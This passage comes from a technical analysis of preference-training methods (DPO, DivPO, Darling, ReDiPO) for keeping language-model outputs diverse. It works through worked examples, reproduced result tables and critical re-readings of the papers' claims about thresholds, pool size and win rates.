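| 0.25 | A, B, C | D, E, F | C over D | 0.20 |

*A over F* is the ordinary DPO pair. It teaches the model to prefer its best answer to its worst, which is good for quality. But A is already the second most likely response per token, so training on this pair makes a common answer more common. It also leaves D out of training, though D is the most likely response and only mediocre.

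*B over F* lowers the chosen answer's reward by only 0.02. B is less likely per token than F, so this pair trains the model to raise the probability of a rarer answer and lower that of a more common one. It still does not directly target D.

*C over D* changes both answers in the pair. The model learns to give C, its least likely answer, more often and D, its most likely answer, less often. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as cutting down the tails of a model's distribution when the model still has some spread, and C is the kind of answer that such training would usually remove. But the reward gap is half as wide, so an error in the reward model is more likely to have reversed the pair. The pair also does not directly reward A and B, which are better than C, or penalise E and F, which are worse than D.

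C was chosen over D because it is both better and rarer, and the loss cannot distinguish between these two reasons. If many pairs share this pattern, the model may learn to write improbable text as well as good text.

The loss also has no term for how common the two answers currently are. If all six responses had ten tokens, D would be $e^9$, or about 8,100, times as likely as C. The DPO margin would still start at 0, because it measures only changes from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two answers become equally likely when the margin reaches 0.9. The loss on the pair is then still 0.34 and the weight on the next step is 0.29, so training continues and starts to make C more common than D. An offline dataset has no pair that favours D over C, so nothing in the data limits this overshoot.

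### Why it matters which response loses

Rejecting a typical response may have the further benefit of limiting the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes. When training lowers the probability of an output that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability moves to the most likely output, and other unlikely outputs can lose probability too. The effect gets stronger as the rejected output gets less likely.

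As an illustration, suppose the six responses are the only possible answers and have five tokens each. The model turns the answers' scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentiated scores. A gradient step against one answer lowers its score and raises every other answer's score in proportion to that other answer's current probability. The table shows the percentages before and after one such step of size 1.

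| Response | Before | After pushing down F | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.9 | 29.7 | 43.6 |
| B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| D | 49.4 | 59.5 | 32.1 |
| E | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| F | 11.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

Pushing down F raises only the share of D, the mediocre answer that already made up half the output, and C loses a quarter of its small share. Pushing down D raises the share of every other answer, even the two worst.

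These figures leave out the chosen half of the DPO gradient. If a model had a single score for each complete answer, the chosen half would cancel the squeezing exactly. But a language model writes token by token, and once two responses diverge, the chosen and rejected halves act on different next-token probabilities and no longer cancel. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) narrows the concern to the harm from continuing to suppress rejected responses that have already become extremely unlikely, since many rejected responses are still informative.

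With the probability score, DivPO rejects the most likely response in the poor set, so it should be at less risk of this at first than a rule that always rejects the lowest-reward response. The advantage may not last in offline training, where the same pair keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response after it has become rare.

### The persona experiment

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on a task where variety is easy to count. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and a current occupation in JSON, a machine-readable text format. The reward was 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else.

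The usual threshold does not work when the reward has only two values. For any $\rho$ below 1, the chosen set would contain the valid outputs and the rejected set the invalid ones, so no pair would teach the model to produce an overused persona less often. The researchers therefore drew both sets from the valid outputs. In these pairs, the chosen persona has a rare attribute and the rejected persona has a common one, but both have a reward of 1.

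Such pairs contain no information about quality. A model trained only on them could drift away from valid JSON without penalty, and the starting model produced valid JSON less than half the time. To protect quality, Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs in which a valid output is preferred to an invalid one. The experiment thus used separate pairs for variety and quality, whereas C over D has to train the model for both.

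They compared DivPO with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO, each trained offline and online, and tried DivPO with both the probability score and word frequency. From each run they selected one checkpoint for testing, after the following numbers of training steps:

| Method | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 500 | 400 |
| DPO | 50 | 400 |
| DivPO, probability | 50 | 50 |
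| DivPO, word frequency | 100 | 350 |

Each selected model then generated 10,000 personas at a temperature of 1.0. The main result is the share of distinct values among valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. This was 54.14 per cent for online DivPO with word frequency and 8.54 per cent for online DPO. If nearly all the outputs were valid, that is about 5,400 distinct values per attribute for DivPO and 850 for DPO. The starting model and the DPO model repeatedly gave the same few names, while DivPO spread its answers much more evenly over the most common values.

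Lanchantin and colleagues describe this result as "45.6% more diverse persona attributes". That figure is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO's diversity (54.14 per cent) and online DPO's (8.54 per cent). The relative increase is 534 per cent. The figure is easy to misread because the 74.6 per cent gain they report for story keywords *is* relative, with the number of unique words rising from 31.1 to 54.3.

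The gain is too large to be noise, but the task suits the method unusually well. Word frequency measures almost the same thing as the test. The reward checks only the format, so a made-up city in valid JSON would count as both good and diverse. The task also uses a single instruction, so the result shows that DivPO can flatten one distribution, but not that the model learns to vary its answers to new prompts.

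Raising the sampling temperature is an alternative that takes less compute. Without further training, the instruct model also spread its names more evenly at a temperature of 1.4 than at 1.0, but the quality of its responses fell as the temperature rose.

### Offline and online training

Ordinary DPO's share of distinct first names fell by nearly half when training moved online, but the selected online checkpoint had also trained for eight times as many steps, which may explain part of the fall. The comparison between the two online methods is fairer because they trained for similar numbers of steps, 400 for DPO and 350 for DivPO with word frequency.

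A feedback loop can explain why online DPO collapses further than offline DPO. The JSON reward scores every valid persona equally, so a common persona is chosen more often only because the pool contains more copies of it. Suppose 60 per cent of valid outputs use the name Emma and 40 per cent use Olga. Emma then appears on the chosen side in about 60 pairs out of 100, and training raises the probability of Emma more often than that of Olga. An offline dataset keeps this ratio throughout training. Online, each new pool comes from the updated model, so Emma's share of the pool, and therefore of the chosen responses, might rise to 65 per cent in the next pool and 72 per cent in a later one.

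The squeezing effect may also contribute. Once nearly all outputs are valid, the invalid ones that DPO still rejects are rare, and lowering the probability of rare outputs shifts probability towards the outputs the model already produces most often.

A similar pattern appeared in mathematics, where the reward also depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model on pairs of one random correct and one random incorrect solution. They varied how often the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. Even when it received them only once every 100 steps, average next-token entropy fell sharply, as it did in every setting except offline DPO. Offline DPO may also have narrowed the model without this showing in the results, because the researchers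 measured entropy on the sampled responses, which in that setting did not come from the current model. Collapse was milder on general instructions, possibly because a reward model gives graded scores.

Adding entropy to the training objective did not easily solve the problem. Performance also changed little when the researchers paired every correct solution in the pool with every incorrect one. That is perhaps unsurprising, since none of those pairs compares an unusual correct solution with a typical correct one.

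DivPO can benefit from sampling new responses during training. If training makes Olga the more common name, Olga becomes the typical persona in the next pool and is rejected. This corrects the overshoot that an offline dataset allows. The correction is strongest when the chosen and rejected sets come from the same group of acceptable outputs, as they do here. With graded rewards and a threshold below one half, a good answer that becomes common is no longer chosen, but it is not rejected either.

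Training offline to preserve variety would lower performance. In the same *Bridging* experiments, offline DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 53 per cent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model judges answers to general instructions, while online DPO had 83 per cent. A pair rule that keeps variety during online training is therefore more useful than one that works only offline.

### The need for pairs

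Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that DivPO needs a loss that compares two responses. Supervised fine-tuning could train a model to imitate the unusual good answer, but it can't use the typical one as a rejected response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, doesn't use pairs either. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

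Several of the same researchers later moved the diversity score into the reward to get round this limit. In Darling, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a classifier sorts a group of responses by meaning. The diversity of a response is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward for training is

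$$r_{\text{Darling}}(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i)\big),$$

where Norm scales diversity to lie between 0 and 1. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each has a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have a diversity of 1. Without further scaling, a repeated pun with a quality reward of 0.90 would count as 0.60 and lose to an original joke at 0.80. Every response in the group contributes to training, and the amount of diversity matters as well as the ranking. DPO's compensation is that it needs to hold only two responses per prompt in memory during a training step.

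Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method on 10,000 real user prompts. On NoveltyBench, the starting model gave 5.28 different answers per prompt, compared with 2.08 after training with GRPO, 4.34 with DivPO and 5.49 with Darling. DivPO therefore prevented much of the loss that GRPO caused, but unlike in the persona experiment, it did not raise variety above the starting point. Darling's lead on this metric may be overstated, because its reward classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier.

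## What the reward threshold trades away

Raising DivPO's threshold ρ leaves more candidates to choose from by diversity on each side of the pair, including more mediocre ones. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5 on story tasks and from 0.1 to 0.5 on general instructions, so their results show roughly how much each increase lowers response quality.

### A share of the range

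ρ is a share of the reward range, not of the responses, so the same value can select very different numbers of responses in different pools. At ρ = 0.25, the earlier pool of six, with rewards from 0.90 for A down to 0.50 for F, splits into three chosen and three rejected responses. Suppose a seventh response, G, breaks off in mid-sentence and scores 0.10. This doubles both the reward range, to 0.80, and the margin for entering each set. At ρ = 0.25, the rejected set then contains only G, so no pair lowers the probability of D, the model's most likely answer. At ρ = 0.4, D enters the chosen set with a reward of 0.60.

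An unusually good response distorts the sets in the opposite direction. If the seventh response scored 1.80 instead, it would be alone in the chosen set at ρ = 0.25, and C, a good answer with a reward of 0.80, would qualify for the rejected set. In ordinary DPO an outlier only replaces one member of the pair, but in DivPO it also changes which other responses count as good or poor.

Real pools can be lopsided in this way. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Finding the Sweet Spot*) note that rewards are often skewed or clustered, although they treat the rewards for each prompt as roughly normal. A rank threshold, such as the top quarter, would fix the number of candidates but admit poor responses whenever a pool had few good ones. Xiao and colleagues measure each reward's position in standard deviations from the mean. In a large pool, a single outlier affects the standard deviation less than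 it affects the range.

If the rewards in a pool of 32 responses are roughly normally distributed, the chosen set would contain about 2 responses at ρ = 0.1, 7 at 0.3 and 11 at 0.4. At ρ = 0.5, the chosen and rejected sets meet at the midpoint of the reward range, and every response belongs to one of them.

### Keywords and stories

The trade-off is clearest in the task where the model lists five words for a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 titles for 1,000 steps at each threshold. The trained models generated 16 lists for each of 1,000 new titles, so each title could yield at most 80 different words. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's list scored higher than the starting model's on ArmoRM, the reward model that had also scored the training responses. The DivPO rows use the probability score.

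| Model | Unique words | Mean reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.01 | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 87.9 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7 |

According to the DivPO abstract, story diversity rose 74.6 per cent "while maintaining similar win rates as standard baselines". That increase was measured at ρ = 0.3, where DivPO's win rate was 67.7 per cent against DPO's 83.5. Ignoring ties, DivPO lost about twice as often as DPO, which is hard to call similar. At ρ = 0.1 the win rates were similar, but DivPO produced only 10 per cent more unique words than DPO.

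The loss looks smaller in mean reward. At ρ = 0.3, DivPO's mean is only about 6 per cent below DPO's, and 40 per cent above the starting model's. At ρ = 0.5, its mean is still well above the starting model's, even though DivPO won only 40 per cent of the comparisons. This is probably because any list that did not contain exactly five words received a reward of 0. A modest number of zeros would lower the starting model's mean sharply but have less effect on its win rate. Much of the gain in mean reward may therefore come from learning to write exactly five words.

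Setting ρ = 0.01 should nearly reproduce DPO, because few responses differ from the best or worst by less than 1 per cent of the reward range. The results still differ from DPO's by 5 words and 4 points of win rate, which gives a sense of how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Differences of that size between rows deserve little weight, but the rise from about 30 words to 54 is far larger.

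A fairer test compares methods at equal quality. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the starting model's sampling temperature and DPO's β, then plotted unique words against mean reward for every setting. At each level of reward, DivPO gave at least as many unique words as the alternatives. This is better evidence for the method than the 74.6 per cent, because it shows that changing the pairs gives a better trade-off between variety and reward than changing the temperature or β. However, the rewards came from ArmoRM, and human readers might value the lists differently.

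The thresholds also complicate the earlier comparison of diversity scores, because the gains quoted there come from ρ = 0.4 for probability and the language-model judge but 0.5 for word frequency. These were apparently the loosest settings at which each model still won more than half its comparisons. The scores rank in the same order at closer win rates, with probability giving 54.3 words at a win rate of 67.7 per cent, word frequency 45.6 at 68.8 per cent, and the judge 42.3 at 71.7 per cent.

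These figures don't measure complete stories. To test those, Lanchantin and colleagues put each list of keywords into a prompt and had the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write a one-paragraph story from it, so the DivPO model supplied only keywords. With DivPO at ρ = 0.3, a set of 16 stories contained 814 unique words, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the starting model. The gain over DPO is 15 per cent, about a fifth of the headline figure. Common words make up much of any paragraph, so the count may understate how much the plots differ. DivPO's mean reward was 0.1600, against 0.1638 for DPO and 0.1609 for the starting model. The loss of quality is small, but DivPO no longer improves on the starting model's reward.

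### General instructions

The most useful test for an ordinary assistant uses real requests. Lanchantin and colleagues took 10,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and sampled 32 responses to each. They scored the responses with ArmoRM, built pairs with the probability score, and trained for 500 steps (about three passes through the data). They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. They measured diversity across 32 answers to each test prompt and calculated win rates from one answer per prompt.

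| Model | Compression ratio | Unique words | Entropy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Standard error | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.250 | 1,393 | 316 | 23.56 | 25.19 | 1.29 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 0.189 | 995 | 127 | 41.30 | 38.83 | 1.42 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.221 | 1,181 | 202 | 42.68 | 41.99 | 1.44 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 0.225 | 1,178 | 189 | 44.07 | 39.66 | 1.44 | 1,835 |
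| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 0.246 | 1,327 | 243 | 41.70 | 41.41 | 1.46 | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 0.260 | 1,455 | 284 | 42.29 | 42.50 | 1.46 | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 0.295 | 1,910 | 506 | 31.31 | 32.82 | 1.39 | 3,878 |

At ρ = 0.4, DivPO's sets of answers contained 46 per cent more unique words than DPO's. The answers were 12 per cent longer, but the compression ratio also rose, even though longer answers tend to lower it. By both measures, DivPO's model was slightly more varied than the starting model. Its length-controlled win rate was nearly 19 points higher, but its entropy was 10 per cent lower.

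The claimed improvement of 2.4 per cent over DPO is much less certain. It is the relative difference between scores of 42.29 and 41.30, or about one point, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but it still leaves out chance variation between training runs.

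DivPO beat DPO on both win rates at all four thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. These eight comparisons all use the same DPO results, so they are not independent evidence. If the DPO model came out a point or two low by chance, DivPO would appear better every time. The win rates also follow no clear pattern as ρ rises. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a wider variety of good training responses leads to better answers. The data are compatible with that, but they support only the weaker claim that the extra variety came with no measured loss of quality between 0.1 and 0.4.

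At ρ = 0.5, the length-controlled win rate is 11 points lower than at 0.4, and answers are 81 per cent longer. The extra length may explain the 31 per cent rise in unique words, but it can't explain the rise in compression ratio, which indicates less repetitive text. Less repetitive text may contain more ideas or be less coherent, and the lower win rate makes a loss of coherence the more likely explanation.

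The fall makes sense because, when the two sets meet at the midpoint, a chosen response can be barely better than the rejected one. If diversity were unrelated to reward, the average reward gap in a pool of 32 responses with normally distributed rewards would be about 1.6 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5, compared with 2.2 at ρ = 0.4 and 4.1 between the best and worst responses. Meanwhile, the difference in probability grows as each set gains more candidates, so the pairs increasingly favour improbable text over good text.

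The increase in length is harder to explain. In a separate experiment with the same training prompts and pool size, answers at ρ = 0.5 averaged 304 words against 284 for DPO, a rise of only 7 per cent. The two experiments use different test prompts, and AlpacaEval measures length in characters rather than words. A limit on answer length in the second test would hide runaway answers, and long strings without spaces would add many characters but few words. It is unclear from the averages which explanation is right. The fall in quality is more certain, because ArmoRM scores also fell in the second test.

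### Larger pools make a loose threshold worse

That second experiment varied the number of responses sampled for each training prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues evaluated the models on about 470 held-out instructions, with ArmoRM as the measure of quality:

| Model | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1803 | 0.1792 | 0.1791 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.1814 | 0.1801 | 0.1798 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 0.1804 | 0.1794 | 0.1790 |
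| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 0.1794 | 0.1780 | 0.1698 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 0.1764 | 0.1776 | 0.1442 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 0.1699 | 0.1620 | 0.1244 |

Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that DivPO is robust to the size of the pool. That holds for thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, where the reward stays within about 0.001 of DPO's, but not for ρ = 0.4, the setting behind the advertised result on AlpacaEval. At that threshold, the reward is 1 or 2 per cent below DPO's with 16 or 32 samples, but 19 per cent below with 64. They note that higher thresholds work better with smaller pools, which is in tension with their claim of robustness.

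A larger pool does harm because the rule then has more candidates to choose from by diversity score. In a normal pool at ρ = 0.4, the chosen set would contain about 6 responses out of 16, 11 out of 32 or 21 out of 64. The lowest reward that qualifies hardly changes, and rises slightly when measured in standard deviations. But the most unusual of 21 responses is more extreme than the most unusual of 6. If diversity scores were normally distributed, it would lie on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.3. On the rejected side, the rule likewise picks the most typical of 21 poor responses. At ρ = 0.1, each set contains only about two responses at all three pool sizes, which explains why the tight threshold is so stable.

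This reasoning suggests that pool size and threshold partly act as a single control, and the results support this. With 64 samples and ρ = 0.3, the model produced 1,760 unique words per set at a reward of 0.1698. With 16 samples and ρ = 0.5, it produced 1,788 at 0.1699. The results are also close at lower values of ρ, with 1,481 words at 0.1790 for 64 samples and ρ = 0.2, and 1,460 at 0.1794 for 16 samples and ρ = 0.3. In these cases, sampling four times as many responses did not improve the trade-off. Anyone who enlarges the pool should therefore lower ρ or set the number of candidates directly.

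Pool size may also help explain why quality fell at ρ = 0.3 on the keyword task but not on general instructions. The keyword task had 100 responses per prompt, which would put about 16 in the chosen set, compared with 7 in a pool of 32. The two tasks also had different judges, so pool size can be only part of the explanation.

### The chosen and rejected sides

DivPO uses the same ρ for the chosen and rejected sets, but quality does not matter equally in both. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this by varying one side of the pair at a time. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT only, and used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and averaged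 each over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Lowering the chosen response's reward from best to low reduced performance by 10.7 points. Raising the rejected response's reward from worst to high reduced it by only 2.9 points, although that change covered a wider span of reward. Per unit of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect of changing the rejected one. Pairs built from the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset show the same asymmetry. Performance varied by 5.7 points when the chosen response changed and by 1.7 points when the rejected one did.

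Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap between the two responses, and the wider gap might have caused some of this. Pan and colleagues therefore kept the chosen responses fixed and swapped the rejected ones. Increasing the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 this way raised the win rate by only 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised it by 7 to 9 points.

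This evidence favours a tight threshold for the chosen set and a looser one for the rejected set. In the original pool of six, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.25 would give A and B as candidates for the chosen response and D, E and F for the rejected one. The rule would then choose B and reject D. This pair still rejects the overused answer but gives up only 0.02 of reward on the chosen side, compared with 0.10 for choosing C over D.

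Whether such pairs would protect variety as well as DivPO's is an open question, because Pan and colleagues measured only performance. Their mathematics gives some reason for optimism. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

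Training favours a response according to how often it appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. Suppose ghosts make up 60 per cent of the chosen monsters and 75 per cent of the rejected ones, and moles make up the rest. The ratios are 0.8 for ghosts and 1.6 for moles, twice as high. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so moles gain a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, relative to ghosts, even though most of the chosen monsters are ghosts. Rejecting typical answers more often can therefore create variety without much change to the chosen responses. The independence assumption is only approximate for DivPO, which draws both responses from the same pool, and training usually stops well before this optimum.

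The rejected response doesn't need to be the worst one available, either. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models on best-against-worst pairs from pools of 5 to 200 responses, and found that larger pools didn't steadily improve the results and often made them worse. They then sampled 200 responses per prompt and tested all 21 pairings of seven positions in the reward distribution. In the best pairs, the chosen response generally came from the top or from two standard deviations above the mean, and the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing responses at plus and minus two standard deviations gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points higher than pairing the best with the worst.

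This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that the worst tier made the best rejected responses. In a normal pool, the worst of five responses lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 lies 2.7 below and is more likely to be broken text from which the model learns little. The worst of 32 lies about 2.1 below, close to the position that Xiao and colleagues recommend. Moving away from the minimum therefore probably did little for DivPO's win rates on AlpacaEval, but could matter more in larger pools.

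The threshold for rejected responses can be loose, but it still needs a limit. When Xiao and colleagues paired chosen responses two standard deviations above the mean with rejected responses one standard deviation above it, the same Llama model's win rate fell to 34.6 per cent. The quality of rejected responses matters little only while they are clearly worse than the chosen ones. In a roughly symmetrical pool, a rejected threshold of 0.5 admits responses up to the mean. This leaves a wide gap if the chosen response comes from near the top, but almost none if the chosen threshold is also 0.5.

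## Pairs matched in quality or length

In DivPO, the chosen response should be both better and rarer than the rejected one, and the DPO loss cannot separate the difference in quality from the difference in rarity. With ReDiPO, Samuel and colleagues instead pair two responses of similar quality and prefer the one that differs more from the rest of the pool, so the label mostly reflects variety.

If correct grammar and a sensible plot are as common among rejected responses as among chosen ones, the chosen and rejected terms of the DPO gradient roughly cancel for those qualities, so training neither strengthens nor weakens them. Unusual ideas appear mainly in chosen responses, so training makes them more likely.

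Training on pairs matched in quality cannot make a model write better answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained for quality, they got poor results from pairs whose rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. Matched pairs therefore suit a model that already answers well and lacks only variety, like the finished instruct model that ReDiPO starts from.

### From 32 samples to a preference pair

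The pipeline takes each training prompt through seven steps:

1. The base model and the instruct model each write 16 responses.
2. The instruct model rewrites each base response in its own style. Its instructions are to keep the draft's topic, answer, stance, tone and facts, and to add nothing that isn't closely tied to the draft.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4 nano, judges every response for safety, and the pipeline removes the unsafe ones.
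4. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores how well each response follows the instruction. The pipeline removes any response that scores below 0.85 times the average of the instruct model's own responses to that prompt.
5. The pipeline drops the prompt if fewer than ten responses remain, or fewer than two that began as base-model drafts.
6. Any two remaining responses whose rewards differ by at most ε, set at 6, can form a pair. The one with the higher marginal diversity (the one less similar to its nearest neighbour) becomes the chosen response.
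7. The pipeline keeps the pairs with the largest differences in marginal diversity, within limits on how many pairs each response and each prompt can supply.

The instruct model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss and serves as its own reference model. The 5,535 training prompts came from the open-question, brainstorming and creative-writing tasks in Dolly-15k, a public instruction dataset. The example command in the project's code repository, *ReDiPO*, samples at temperature 0.9. The repository's instructions also include a script that drops base responses when the instruct model's response is clearly better. Samuel and colleagues do not list that comparison among their filters, so anyone reproducing the results should check whether the code applies it.

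"Similar quality" is a loose description of a reward difference of up to 6. If the rewards followed the Bradley–Terry model, the better response would win 99.8 per cent of comparisons at a gap of 6, and 73 per cent even at a gap of 1. Samuel and colleagues set ε relative to the spread of rewards among instruct responses, not to a fixed standard of equality. The labelling rule, which ignores reward, probably affects quality more than the band does. The better response is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so the differences can cancel over the whole dataset. But they cancel fully only if unusual responses are, on average, no worse than typical ones, and rewritten base drafts may well be worse.

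The reward model may also favour typical text, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue human raters do. An unusual response would then be better than a typical one with the same score, so matching on reward would err in favour of quality. The bias would also push some good, unusual responses below the quality floor.

Setting that floor as a share of the average is awkward when the reward has no fixed zero. If the instruct responses average 20, the floor is 17, which leaves a reasonable margin. If they average 2, the floor is 1.7, which leaves almost none. If they average −4, the floor is −3.4, which is above the average, so a typical instruct response fails.

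The safety judge removed 1 to 2 per cent of responses. The quality filter then removed 59 per cent of the remainder for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 55 per cent for OLMo-3-7B and 48 per cent for Qwen3-4B. For LLaMA, it removed 102,331 responses. Only about 88,000 responses came from base drafts, so at least 14,000 of those removed were the instruct model's own.

### One prompt, five candidates

Suppose the prompt is a request for an underground monster and the pool contains five responses, though the actual pipeline would drop a prompt with so few. The rewards and similarities here are invented.

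| Response | Source | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: the ghost of a lost child | Instruct | 27 |
| B: a spirit made of a lost child's tears | Instruct | 21 |
| C: a mole that steals voices | Base, rewritten | 20.5 |
| D: a golem that guards the only ladder | Base, rewritten | 24 |
| E: advice on game design, with no monster | Base, rewritten | 12 |

The two instruct responses average 24, which sets the floor at 20.4 and excludes E. Suppose the similarity is 0.92 between A and B, 0.45 between A and C, 0.60 between A and D, 0.48 between B and C, 0.62 between B and D, and 0.55 between C and D. Marginal diversity is then 0.08 for both A and B, 0.45 for C and 0.38 for D.

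| Responses | Reward gap | Diversity gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.37 | C over B |
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.30 | D over A |
| B and D | 3.0 | 0.30 | D over B |
| C and D | 3.5 | 0.07 | C over D |
| A and B | 6.0 | 0.00 | Tie, no useful label |
| A and C | 6.5 | 0.37 | Outside the band |

The best pair is C over B, which trains the model to prefer the mole to a ghost of almost the same quality. Best-against-worst pairing on the same four responses would choose A over C and train the model to write more ghosts. The band also permits D over A, where the golem is preferred although its reward is 3 lower, so this pair increases variety but somewhat reduces quality.

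The quality filter and the band exclude some of the same pairs. If E had stayed in the pool, the band would have kept it out of every pair, because even C's reward is 8.5 higher. But without the filter, two useless responses with similar rewards could still form a pair, and the more unusual one would be chosen. If the band were also removed, E could be paired with any response and would probably be chosen because of its low similarity to the rest.

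Nothing in these pairs indicates how common moles should become. Samuel and colleagues soften the labels by treating each as 95 per cent certain, which changes the loss on a pair to

$$-0.95\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.05\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

Unlike the plain DPO loss, this loss has a minimum at a finite margin, $m = \log 19 \approx 2.94$. Qwen and OLMo were trained with β = 0.03, so reaching that margin would multiply the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by $e^{98}$. With a single pass through the data, training would almost certainly end long before that.

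### What the base model contributes

If 1 per cent of an instruct model's monsters are something other than a ghost, 16 samples will all be ghosts 85 per cent of the time, and no pairing rule can then promote a different monster. A 90 per cent chance of seeing one requires about 230 samples. The base model supplies other monsters with less sampling. On the monster prompt, Qwen's base model produced a serpent born of dark magic, a creature of forgotten technology, a golem and a lich.

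Raw base responses make poor training examples. When Samuel and colleagues asked LLaMA's base model to name one style of combat sport, three of its ten responses listed several and two said only "martial arts". Rewriting can fix a response's style while keeping its idea. It also removes a misleading source of diversity, since a raw response can look diverse merely because it doesn't read like an assistant's answer. Training on such a response could teach the model that style instead of the idea.

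One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model to see whether they kept the topic of the draft:

| Model | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Samuel and colleagues attribute most of Qwen's losses to the drafts, several of which were empty or incoherent. Those drafts contained no idea for the instruct model to preserve, so it presumably supplied its own. Such a response would easily pass the quality filter and count as a base response, but it would add nothing new to the pool. This may partly explain why Qwen kept the largest share of prompts after filtering, 63 per cent against LLaMA's 35, even though its rewrites were the least faithful. The check was small, and it concerned the topic of each response, a looser test than whether the answer stayed the same.

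Qwen's distinct_k rose from 2.56 to 6.00 despite the poor rewrites. A few good alternatives may be enough for a large gain, and eight of the 16 rewrites would remain even if only half kept the draft's idea.

Prompting the instruct models for uncommon, original answers, using three system prompts, raised distinct_k on average to 3.75 for Qwen, from 5.57 to 6.34 for OLMo, and only from 5.16 to 5.21 for LLaMA. After ReDiPO, OLMo and LLaMA scored 7.43 and 7.42. Such prompts take almost no effort to use, but they do not recover most of the missing variety.

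Sample outputs suggest that the model learns to vary its answers in general, rather than learning particular answers from the base model. After ReDiPO, LLaMA's ten replies about combat sports named boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. The base model's five valid replies named boxing four times and judo once, which is no more varied than the instruct model's eight for boxing, one for karate and one for judo. On the monster prompt, Samuel and colleagues count ten distinct archetypes after ReDiPO, including a spider and a stone. The range is wider than before, but seven of the ten names still contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom", as the ghosts' names often did. Their counting also looks generous, since they count eight distinct monsters for the ordinary DPO model but describe those eight as the same child spirit.

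### Removing one part at a time

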